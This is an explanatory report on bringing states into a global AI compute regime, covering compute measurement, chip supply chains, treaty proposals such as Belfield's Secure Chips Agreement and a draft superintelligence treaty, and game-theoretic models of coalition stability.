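# How to bring states into a global AI compute regime: the incentives and the research needed to design them

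## Compute governance and why membership matters

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it needs. Building an advanced AI system takes data, algorithms and compute, the processing power that runs the algorithms over the data. Data and algorithms are information that anyone with a copy can pass on, but compute comes from physical hardware. The relevant hardware is AI chips, high-end processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres, as distinct from the chips in phones and laptops. A government that wants a say over advanced AI can try to find out who holds AI chips, decide who may buy more, or restrict how owners use them.

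One government can do only part of the work of governing AI compute alone, because the firms that design the chips, the factories that make them and the data centres that run them are in different countries. This is the reason for proposing a compute regime, an agreement under which states report, limit or allow inspection of AI chip use on their territory. No global compute regime exists as of December 2026, though researchers have drafted treaties for one. Whether such a regime could work depends a good deal on which states join.

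### Counting compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The total for a training run (the computation in which a model learns from data) is the number of chips multiplied by the maximum speed of each, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds.

Take a cluster that the American cloud company Oracle has announced, with up to 131,072 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases on AI hardware, lists its peak speed as 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ per chip. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and

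2.9 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If a rule applied to every run above 10²⁶ FLOP, this one would cross the line on about its tenth day.

Analysts measure stocks of chips in a different unit, the H100-equivalent, which converts a mix of chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same combined speed. The Oracle cluster comes to about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

### Why compute is governable at all

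*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard answer, which rests on four properties of compute. Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The biggest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts and holds the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100 chips by Epoch AI's count. Compute is excludable, because a seller can decline to ship a chip, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It is also quantifiable, as the arithmetic above shows, and its production is concentrated in very few firms.

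The supply chain for AI chips is highly concentrated. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, identified several steps where one company has 80% or more of the world market. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the leading-edge chips. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most AI chips. According to Epoch AI, chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for the large majority of the world's AI compute.

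Compute governance has limits. Sastry and colleagues concede that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, so a satellite image of a big building does not show what is inside, and that a determined state could build underground at extra cost. Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and some narrow systems with dangerous uses need little compute. Once a model exists, a single copy can run on modest hardware almost anywhere. Compute governance is therefore most effective at controlling the training of large general-purpose models and much less effective at controlling what people later do with them.

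### What a regime could ask of its members

The possible duties run from light to heavy, roughly in the order of how much a state gives away.

1. A chip registry. Makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of AI chips to a ledger that auditors can check. Engineers have yet to settle how to give each chip a cheap identifier that resists tampering.
2. Reports on large data centres. Owners declare where their clusters are and how much computing power each contains. The United States required this of companies under Executive Order 14110, from October 2023 until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
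3. Customer checks by cloud firms. Most AI developers rent their chips, so the firms that rent them out can verify who the customer is, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judged that these firms could probably also tell a large training run from other work, and measure its size, from billing and usage data they already have. They could not tell what data the customer trains on without seeing the customer's files.
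4. Notice of large training runs. A developer informs an authority before starting any run above a set number of FLOP.
5. Inspection. Outsiders visit sites or examine records. This is the most intrusive form of verification, the means by which members check that others keep the rules. A body that gathered such information would also become a prime target for spies.
6. Caps. Members accept a ceiling on the size of a training run or cluster. Sastry and colleagues describe two technical routes: physical limits on the links between chips, so that owners cannot join them into one huge machine, and controls that let a run start only when several parties consent.

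The first four are mostly paperwork, but inspection exposes some of a state's secrets and a cap reduces its capability.

### Where the compute is

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 states that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China 15%, and the rest of the world 10%. These shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity, and Epoch AI has since retired it. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also used Epoch AI data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little of China's infrastructure is publicly visible.

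A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), is based on customs records and domestic production instead of a list of known machines. It puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The two methods miss quite different things, but their estimates of the American share differ by only a few points, so that share is probably about right. China's share is less certain, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

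The location of compute is also a poor guide to who controls it. On Epoch AI's figures, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting their data centres in every country. Chinese firms also rent compute abroad, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis from November 2026, estimates that this makes up about a fifth of China's supply. The drafters of a regime therefore have to decide whether to assign duties by where compute is located, who owns it or who uses it, since each choice produces a rather different list of indispensable members.

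### What absent states can do

The mildest problem is free-riding. If members prevent a dangerous training run, everyone is safer, including states that did not report or cap their compute. A free-rider with no chips leaves no gap in the regime's coverage, but it gives members a reason to question why they accept the burdens of membership.

A compute haven, a state that attracts AI developers by staying outside the rules, does more damage. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight of cloud firms succeeds only if many countries adopt it, because AI work will otherwise move to places with laxer rules. This prediction is based on incentives, and the closest thing to a test of it is Johor, in southern Malaysia. Three data centres there hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk. The parallel is imperfect, since those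 tenants went abroad for chips they could not import and not to escape supervision at home. Still, it shows that large AI workloads can move across a border when the rules differ.

Chips, or remote access to them, can also be diverted to users whom the rules bar. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap suggests diversion but doesn't prove it. Even so, a chip registry that relied on the exporting country's records would have missed more than four-fifths of the trade that China recorded.

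How much one country's absence matters depends on what the regime is for. Suppose members cap training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, the Oracle cluster would reach the cap in about 100 days. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a world stock of some 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so that cluster is about 1.4% of the total. If a country with that share stayed out, a reporting system would still cover 98.6% of the world's compute, but a cap would not bind anyone who could build or rent there.

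This comparison applies only if the outsider can get the chips. If the supplier states (those that host an indispensable step in making AI chips) are members and keep withholding chips from outsiders, most other countries cannot become havens even if they want to. The suppliers are therefore the most important members for a registry, while states with large rental markets are the most important for customer checks. A cap needs the two leading AI powers, the suppliers, and every state that already has a big cluster.

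*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, weighs four reasons for states to act together on each issue: harms that cross borders, firms that seek out lax rules, uneven capacity to regulate, and the need for national systems to fit together. It finds a strong case for joint oversight of compute providers, but a weaker or mixed case for joint action on chip distribution. One plausible explanation is that a few suppliers can manage chip distribution among themselves, while cloud customers can always look for another provider.

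It is hard to design a regime with both breadth (how many states join) and depth (how much the regime requires of them). Heavier duties make joining more burdensome, and they also increase the number of states whose absence would make the regime fail.

### Four types of state

| Type of state | Examples | What it would gain | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier states | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Partners who help enforce limits on where chips go | Sales to outsiders, and some freedom over export policy |
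| The two leading AI powers | United States, China | Assurance that the rival is not racing ahead in secret | Secrecy about their own capacity and, under a cap, freedom to expand |
| Host states | United Arab Emirates, Malaysia | A dependable supply of chips and the investment that comes with it | Customers who dislike questions, and some control over their own sites |
| Compute-poor states | Most other countries | Compute, models, money or skills, and a part in the decisions | Little today, but the option of hosting on laxer terms later |

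The United States is both the rival China wants to restrain and the supplier from which nearly everyone wants chips, and most of the bargaining problem follows from these two roles. The other supplier states have narrower leverage. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements in 14 layers. The United States and China are present in most or all layers, and many other countries are present in one or two. The report also distinguishes where a firm is headquartered from where it produces. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one of the country's recorded positions involves work done there. Vietnamese firms supply one element, while work on four takes place in Vietnam. Neither a headquarters nor a production site by itself gives a government control, so a treaty that obliges "the supplier" to stop a shipment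 would have to specify which government must act.

Host states depend on imported chips now but may feel less dependent later. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes that Gulf governments are offering energy and capital to attract AI developers. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's retired dataset is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with a target date of 2030. Epoch very roughly estimates that the finished campus would have 20 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. Plans of this size often shrink, but if even a fraction of the campus is built, a host that would accept conditions today in return for chips will have much more bargaining power in a few years.

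Compute-poor states are the most numerous group. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites University of Oxford research showing that only 32 countries host data centres fit for advanced AI. The UN panel adds that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The absence of compute-poor states would do little to undermine a compute cap in the short run, but it would badly weaken any claim that the regime represents the world, and some of these countries will eventually host such data centres.

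### Joining, complying and staying

Participation means signing, complying and staying in, and an incentive that secures one may do nothing for the others. Signing is the easiest. A state can fail to carry out its duties even in good faith, and the UN panel reports that even in advanced economies most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. Because chips are durable, a state that joins to get a delivery can leave the following year and keep the hardware, unless later deliveries or some control built into the chips give it a reason to stay.

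Five kinds of incentive recur in proposals for bringing states in and keeping them.

- Access is the most direct. Under conditional chip access, a state may import AI chips only if it meets the regime's rules.
- Shared benefits are compute, model access, money or skills that richer members pass on to others. They matter most to states that could not afford many chips even with permission to buy them.
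- Penalties on outsiders, such as trade restrictions, make staying out more expensive.
- Assurance about rivals is the promise that others are bound too and that members can check. For the two leading powers it may be the main reason to join.
- A voice in decisions gives members a part in setting and applying the rules. Where it shifts the balance of power between states it becomes power sharing, which the states that now hold the power have obvious reasons to resist.

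The strength of each incentive depends on a state's outside option, meaning what it can get without joining. Legal alternatives to American chip designs are still limited: Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggled and rented chips are also outside options, and for China they have been much larger than that percentage suggests. An offer of access is worth less to a state that can already smuggle or rent chips. Supplier states that want to use access as an inducement therefore have to police diversion first.

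## Treaty drafts and proposals: what members gain and outsiders lose

Researchers have written several proposals for governing AI chips or AI training across borders, from short essays to a treaty text with fifteen articles. These proposals make the incentives listed above more concrete, because each has to specify who would give what to whom, and on what conditions. Readers can judge a proposal's design by checking whether the reward reaches the states that need persuading, whether the penalty would hurt the right outsiders, and whether anyone is assigned to decide who has kept the rules.

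A draft treaty or proposal is not evidence that a government would sign it, as the writers mostly admit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but state that the political will for it does not exist. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe combining export controls, production caps, licences and chip registries into a "pause button" for large training runs. They do not assume that governments are ready for it either.

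Agreement among the proposals is also weaker evidence than it appears, because some of them share authors or sources. Haydn Belfield, who devised the best-known chip bargain, co-wrote the paper by Sastry and colleagues on why compute is governable. Al Ramiah and colleagues take most of their mechanisms from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the draft treaty. The proposals' repeated reliance on the concentrated chip supply chain is therefore closer to one argument repeated than to several independent findings.

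### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the plainest version of conditional chip access, modeled on the nuclear regime. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safeguards for nuclear sites and inspects them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with those safeguards. Belfield's scheme applies the same condition to chips instead of uranium, and it works in five steps.

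1. Governments regulate frontier AI (the largest and most capable models) at home. Developers give notice of large training runs, describe their security and share the results of safety tests.
2. An international AI agency turns these national rules into common safeguards and monitors compliance. It would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and might later audit data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share benefits.
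3. The supplier states agree to export large quantities of top AI chips only to states that the agency finds compliant.
4. A state that fails the test cannot buy. If it later mends its ways, the members can reassess.
5. Chips go out of date quickly, so a certified state has to keep buying, and therefore has to keep complying.

Belfield would build up to this gradually. He would start with a chip registry, which he thinks could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He would then add records of who is responsible for each chip, random audits and security features in the hardware. Members would tie imports to certification only at the end. The restriction is narrow, since top AI chips make up less than 1% of even high-end chips.

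The fifth step matters most for keeping members in. As the previous section noted, a state might join to get a delivery and then leave with the hardware. Belfield answers that hardware without fresh supplies soon stops being competitive. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. As a rough illustration, suppose a state could match the world's largest training run on the day its supplies stopped. On that trend, it could manage less than a quarter of the largest run a year later and about a twentieth after two years, which is a heavy penalty for a state that wants to compete at the frontier.

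However, this penalty only weakens the state relative to others, because it can keep using its old chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year, so an expelled state could train a more capable model every year on the same machines. Members can tolerate this if they mainly fear that a rival will undercut their industry, but not if they fear that anyone at all will train a dangerous model.

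A second difficulty is that old chips lose their competitive value because the frontier moves, and a cap on training runs is meant to stop it from moving. Under a strict cap, a five-year-old cluster might still be able to do the largest run allowed. Belfield does not propose a fixed ceiling, so this objection does not apply to his scheme, but a negotiator could not add a cap to it and expect the fifth step to keep working.

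### Three risks that Belfield concedes

The first objection is that denying chips to states gives them a reason to evade the controls by smuggling chips, developing methods that need less compute, and building their own chip industry. Belfield replies that the existing export controls already create these motives, that smuggling was small by most assessments, and that self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. The export controls still create these motives, but the claim about smuggling is out of date, since smuggled chips may now make up about a third of China's compute.

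Belfield also grants that critics may see an unfair hierarchy, as they do in the NPT, between states allowed to hold a dangerous technology and states that are not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as big chip importers that could resent it. He does not answer this objection specifically. His general reply is that American export controls already shape the world market and will continue, so critics should compare his plan with those controls rather than with free trade.

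Any state could in principle earn a chip certificate, whereas the NPT reserved nuclear-weapon status for states that had tested a weapon before 1967. Whether this would satisfy a Gulf government depends on who decides which states qualify. If the suppliers and their allies write the safeguards, staff the agency and own most of the chips, an applicant may reasonably suspect that certificates are granted as favours.

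The last risk is tension with China. Belfield argues that his agreement is milder than the 2024 export controls, which he describes as cutting off advanced chips altogether, because it would let China regain access by offering verifiable assurances. But he also expects that the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fears of espionage. China would then have to open its data centres to an agency run by its rivals to buy chips from them, and it seems unlikely to see this as a concession.

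### Certifying governments, and starting with fewer of them

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 that an international AI organisation should certify jurisdictions, with trade limits on those that fail. They modelled certification on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and national defences against money laundering. Belfield contrasts this with the agency he proposes, which would monitor firms and computing clusters directly, and regards the two approaches as ends of a spectrum.

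Auditing a government's oversight is less intrusive than auditing its data centres, because the auditors need to see laws, budgets and enforcement records but may never need to see a model. States that guard their secrets should therefore find certification easier to accept. Certification is also easier to cheat, because a government can maintain an excellent regulator while running a secret project that the regulator never visits. For this reason, certification seems well suited to customer checks and chip registries but poorly suited to a cap.

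Trade limits also let a regime put pressure on more states. Refusing to sell chips does little to a country that can make its own, but refusing to buy its AI products may hurt it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team recommends banning imports of AI services from non-member countries, partly to protect members' firms from competitors that spend less on safety. A compute-poor state, which sells no AI services and buys few chips, would lose little from either a chip embargo or an import ban.

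*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives the leading role to the United States and its democratic allies. Its model is President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States used its early lead in nuclear technology to make commitments about promoting peaceful uses and reducing the dangers. In the interview *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*, Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja (2024) discuss how these countries could apply the idea by regulating AI supply chains. A leader can trade access for good behaviour only while other countries have no comparable supplier, so the offer is worth most at the start.

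Heim and colleagues suggest a more modest beginning, with oversight clubs of states that host cloud providers. A club needs few signatories and could still cover much of the world's AI compute, because a few American companies own most of it. But customers can move to states with laxer rules. Unless the members also control where chips go, a state outside the club loses nothing and may gain the business that leaves. A small club is therefore useful for testing procedures but gives other states little reason to join.

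### A treaty in which owning chips is the reward

Scher and colleagues have a far more ambitious goal than Belfield, and the duties they propose are correspondingly heavy. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses people at all mental tasks) until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades.

- Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Oracle cluster described earlier would reach that total in under two and a half hours.
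- For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are present at the site.
- Within 120 days, members move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Members also restrict research that would make AI more capable in general or would make cheating harder to detect.

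In return, members may go on making, buying and using AI chips. Sales between members carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Sales of chip-making equipment need the consent of both the United States and China, even between members, because the drafters worry that a state might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. They describe lawful, supervised possession of chips as a positive incentive to join.

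Malaysia can own AI chips today without signing anything. Under the draft, joining would let it keep chips, with inspectors present, that the coalition would otherwise try to take away. This is more a threat than a reward. It may be very effective, but only once the coalition is strong enough to make it impractical for non-members to own chips. It could therefore help bring in later members, but not the first few.

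Permission to own chips is worth little to states that have none unless somebody helps pay for them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team partly addresses this by suggesting that members share computing clusters for socially useful purposes, and that richer members give poorer ones technical help and cover a share of the costs. These look like the more useful incentives for most of the world, but they are much less developed than the controls. Neither text specifies how much compute a poor member could expect, or for how long.

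Outsiders face escalating penalties. They first lose chip supplies, then face sanctions and visa bans. If an outsider approaches superintelligence, members may sabotage or bomb its hardware as a last resort. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside member states, though the drafters note that members could end this access. While it lasts, a state that wants to use AI but not own data centres can stay outside the treaty fairly comfortably.

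The arrangements for judging compliance favour the two founders. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, runs the regime by consensus, and each can veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. A surprise inspection of a suspected site also needs consensus, so either founder could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this with continuous monitoring at declared sites and with separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts. Other members can recommend amendments but cannot vote on them. The draft is strong on three of the five incentives (access, penalties and assurance) but gives most members almost no voice.

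### The price of leaving

Exit terms affect who joins as well as who stays. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would remain a legitimate target if it pursued superintelligence. In theory, these terms prevent a state from joining to get chips and then leaving with them.

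Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a similar cap and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed and that no member can switch off another's data centres. Great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputation. States that see no plausible way to leave the agreement would be more likely to break it or to never join.

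Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving. An outsider that was far behind might acquire enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and start building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to complete. If members had to wait longer than that to leave, the outsider might catch up while they were still bound. Four months would fall at the 28th percentile of notice periods among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, so it is short but not unusual.

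The stricter terms could probably work for a small or medium-sized state, because the large members could enforce them. Nobody could make the United States or China give up its data centres, so for those two Finke's assumption about reputation is the realistic one, whatever the treaty says. In practice, a harsh exit clause would bind the weaker members more tightly than the founders, and governments such as Malaysia's or the UAE's would surely notice this before signing.

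### A framework that starts from the poorer states

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, proposes very different terms. It puts the United Nations at the centre. One of its precedents is the climate law principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every state has duties that vary with its means. Applied to AI, this would leave the leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models and give poorer states lighter obligations.

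The World Internet Conference proposes more specific benefits than most of the other plans do. They include technology transfer, AI development funds run through the World Bank and regional banks, long-term training, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets. Part of the case for them is that AI chips often cost 10 to 30 times as much, relative to income, in African countries as in developed ones. The Conference also wants states to coordinate the management of computing power and chips. But it regards export controls as part of the problem, and its recommendations do not make chip deliveries depend on compliance. The main sanction is harm to a state's reputation, through regular public assessments of how it takes part.

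Differentiated duties make sense for reports and contributions, because the rest of the regime can still work if a poor state files a simpler return or pays less. They make much less sense for a cap, because a state allowed to exceed it would be a legal haven for oversized training runs. The climate analogy doesn't hold here, because one country's extra emissions add a little to a shared total, while one dangerous training run could be enough to defeat the cap's purpose.

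The table sets out the terms of the four proposals that differ most.

| Proposal | Who starts it | What members must do | What members receive | What outsiders lose | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Regulate frontier AI to common safeguards; track top chips | Permission to import top chips in bulk | Bulk purchases of top chips | International AI agency |
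| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and co-authors) | States willing to have their oversight audited | Enforce agreed standards at home | Certified status and normal trade | Some trade with certified states | International AI organisation, which checks governments |
| Superintelligence treaty (Scher and colleagues) | United States and China | Cap training, move chips to monitored sites, restrict research | Lawful possession of chips; assurance about rivals | Chips and chip-making equipment; in extreme cases, the hardware itself | Technical body under an American and Chinese veto |
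| UN-centred framework (World Internet Conference) | United Nations members | Duties scaled to each state's means | Technology, finance, training and a voice | Mainly reputation | UN platform with public reviews |

The two columns on gains and losses suggest a trade-off. The proposals with the most leverage over outsiders give ordinary members the least say. The framework with the most generous terms gives chip owners no obvious reason to pay for those terms.

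### Would the supplier states agree?

Belfield's proposal has the attraction of needing active participation from only five governments. In his account, they cooperate on export controls because they share concerns about China and because four of them value their ties with the fifth, the United States. These motives support a regime that excludes China, but they would do little to bring the suppliers into a treaty that makes China a joint governor, as Scher and colleagues propose. Under that treaty, the suppliers would have to act from fear of superintelligence alone and accept that the Council could limit the world's annual output of AI chips. Taiwan, whose factories make most of those chips, would not be a party. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

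Finke assumes the signatories are the NATO members and China, a group that includes the United States and the Netherlands but not Taiwan, Japan or South Korea. This shows how easily a planner can overlook suppliers. Finke expects the signatories to press other states to join, which would matter a good deal for these three.

A threat to withhold chips is also more reliable than a promise to supply them. If a chip needs an American design, a Taiwanese factory and a Dutch machine, any one of the three governments can keep it from an outsider, provided that government can still control the designs or machines it has already delivered. Supplying a newly certified state requires the consent of all three. Belfield's certificate lifts a prohibition on exports without obliging anyone to sell, so a host state that has spent money on compliance could still be refused chips because one supplier dislikes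 its foreign policy. A guarantee of supply would make the offer more attractive, but the suppliers would give up some of the freedom that makes them powerful.

### Would the first members pay?

The early costs of a registry or certification scheme look bearable: some paperwork, a new agency, and lost sales to uncertified buyers. Belfield argues that states with their own rules would accept these costs to keep a compute haven from undercutting them. This argument depends on the founding states having rules to protect. He wrote in September 2024, four months before President Trump revoked the American reporting order. A government that has dropped its own reporting requirements has less reason to worry about being undercut by countries without them.

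The founders of a cap would bear a much heavier burden. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that secrets might leak through inspections. They also have the Executive Council's members fund the regular budget. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that founders would have to carry so much because outsiders are expensive to monitor and more numerous at the beginning, and because small states find the expense large relative to their economies. Companies that fear foreign competition would also lobby against joining.

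In this group of proposals, Washington and Beijing agree because they have become frightened of AI. Finke assumes that the signatories rate the danger from AI about as highly as governments rated nuclear war in the 1960s. Scher and colleagues say that as of mid-2025 neither power was concerned enough. Agreement depends almost entirely on this fear, since two governments that felt it would hardly need inducements, and nothing in the draft would otherwise be worth a halt to their AI industries. The incentives in these texts are designed for other states.

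### Could a regime survive without China or the United States?

The effect of a Chinese refusal depends on which duty China refuses. A cap would fail quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without enforcing the rule elsewhere, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. These are rough figures from 2025, but the gap would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion. Chip registries, customer checks and certification can start without China, and Belfield expects them to. China could then sell chips to other countries without asking for a certificate, but Huawei still produces so little compared with Nvidia that this is a weak alternative for now. A later section considers how long chips will remain scarce.

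An American refusal would be worse for every plan that relies on chips. American companies design most of the chips and own most of the compute, and Belfield, O'Keefe, and Scher and colleagues all place the United States among the founders. A United Nations framework could go ahead without the United States, but it would have few chips to offer and no way to withhold any. In theory, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could put pressure on the United States through the indispensable steps in chip production that they control. But it is an ally that several of them depend on for defence, and none of these proposals assumes they would try.

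## Formal models of when states join

A draft treaty can specify what each member would receive, but a government deciding whether to sign also has to guess what other governments will do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. A game consists of players (here, states), the choices each player has, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player values each outcome. An outcome is an equilibrium if no player would do better by changing only its own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, so the equilibrium is that no one cooperates, even though all would be better off if everyone did.

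These models are useful for finding out which quantity a result depends on, but much less useful for predicting what governments will do, because modellers usually have to make up the payoffs.

### When a coalition is stable

Economists call a coalition internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Let M(k) be a member's payoff when the coalition has k members, and O(k) an outsider's. A member that leaves becomes an outsider to a coalition of k − 1 members, so internal stability requires M(k) ≥ O(k − 1). External stability requires O(k) ≥ M(k + 1).

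An agreement that passes both tests is self-enforcing, meaning it holds without a world government to police it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied two models of such agreements. In both models, when many countries share the problem, a self-enforcing agreement achieves little more than no agreement would.

Cooperation would help most when many states are involved, but large coalitions are unstable in the simple model that opens *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015). A state acting alone in this model considers only the climate damage it suffers itself. Two equal states would then make half the effort that would be best for them jointly, and ten would make only a tenth. Stable coalitions have just two or three members, however many states there are, because each new member raises the effort that is best for the group. Members must then do more, which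 makes leaving more attractive. Ten equal states would split into five pairs and reach a fifth of the best level.

### An example with ten states

Suppose ten equal states are considering a compute regime. Joining lowers a state's payoff by 3, but the added safety raises every state's payoff by 1, including its own. With k members, a member's payoff is k − 3 and an outsider's is k. Joining therefore lowers a state's payoff by 3 − 1 = 2 overall, regardless of how many others have joined. As a result, nobody joins and every state gets 0, although full membership would give each state 10 − 3 = 7.

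One remedy is a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty has no effect until a set number of states have joined. If the minimum is three, three members only break even (3 − 3 = 0), but none gains by leaving because the treaty would lapse. The seven outsiders get 3 each, and none would gain by joining because a fourth member would get only 1.

If the clause requires all ten states to sign, each in effect chooses between 7 and 0. Signing is also safe, since no duties begin until the last state has signed. However, the choice is between 7 and 0 only if states believe that the treaty will be void once any of them leaves. If one state left, the other nine would get 6 each by carrying on without it and 0 by giving up. They would be strongly tempted to carry on, and the state that left would get 9, so a state that expects them to carry on will leave.

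If a treaty takes effect only once every state has joined, the most reluctant state can hold up the rest. For a compute regime, it may be better to require that specific states join, those whose absence would defeat the purpose, such as the chip suppliers, than to require a set number of signatures.

### Chip access, tipping points and the outside option

Now let membership also bring access to AI chips, worth 0.5 for each other member. A state's outside option is worth a share s of that value. If k other states have joined, joining changes a state's payoff by

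−2 + 0.5k(1 − s),

so a state joins once k reaches 4/(1 − s).

| Other states already in | Gain from joining if s = 0 | if s = 0.5 | if s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 0.25 | −0.2 |

If outsiders can get no chips at all, a state joins once four others have. With fewer members than that, joining would leave it worse off, so there are two stable outcomes, one with no members and one with all ten, and four members is the tipping point between them. A sponsor that wants all ten to join has to help only the first few. Once all ten are in, each is better off by 2.5 than it would be outside, so the help can stop.

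When outsiders can get half the value elsewhere, the tipping point rises to eight others. If two members then left a complete regime of ten, each of the remaining eight would have only seven partners and would do better outside, so they would leave too. With no outside option, the regime could lose five members and still hold.

At s = 0.6, a state would need ten others, but there are only nine. The last state to decide would lose 0.2 by joining, so a payment of 0.2 would offset its loss. If all members contributed equally to such payments, each would pay in as much as it received, and the payments would give no incentive to join. The money therefore has to come from a sponsor with more at stake than the others.

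Near the tipping point, small changes in the outside option have large effects. Raising s from 0 to 0.5 doubles the number of partners a state needs, and raising it to 0.6 makes the regime impossible without payments. For the last state to decide, cutting s from 0.6 to 0.5 is worth as much as a payment of 0.45. A supplier state with a limited budget may therefore do better to spend it on policing diversion than on subsidies. All these numbers are invented, and a later section looks at what chips and their substitutes are actually worth to states.

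### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposes using trade to penalise states that stay out of a climate club. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. To see who would join, he modelled a world of 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

| Agreed carbon price per ton of CO₂ | Modelled membership |
|---|---|
| Any of the four, no tariff | No region joins |
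| $12.50 or $25 | All regions join at tariffs of about 2% or more |
| $50 | About three regions, in shifting combinations, at 2%; all but two at 6% |
| $100 | Never all regions, even at 10% |

The tariff changes the decision to join even for the biggest economies. At a carbon price of $25, with all other high-income countries in the club, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion if the club put a 4% tariff on outsiders.

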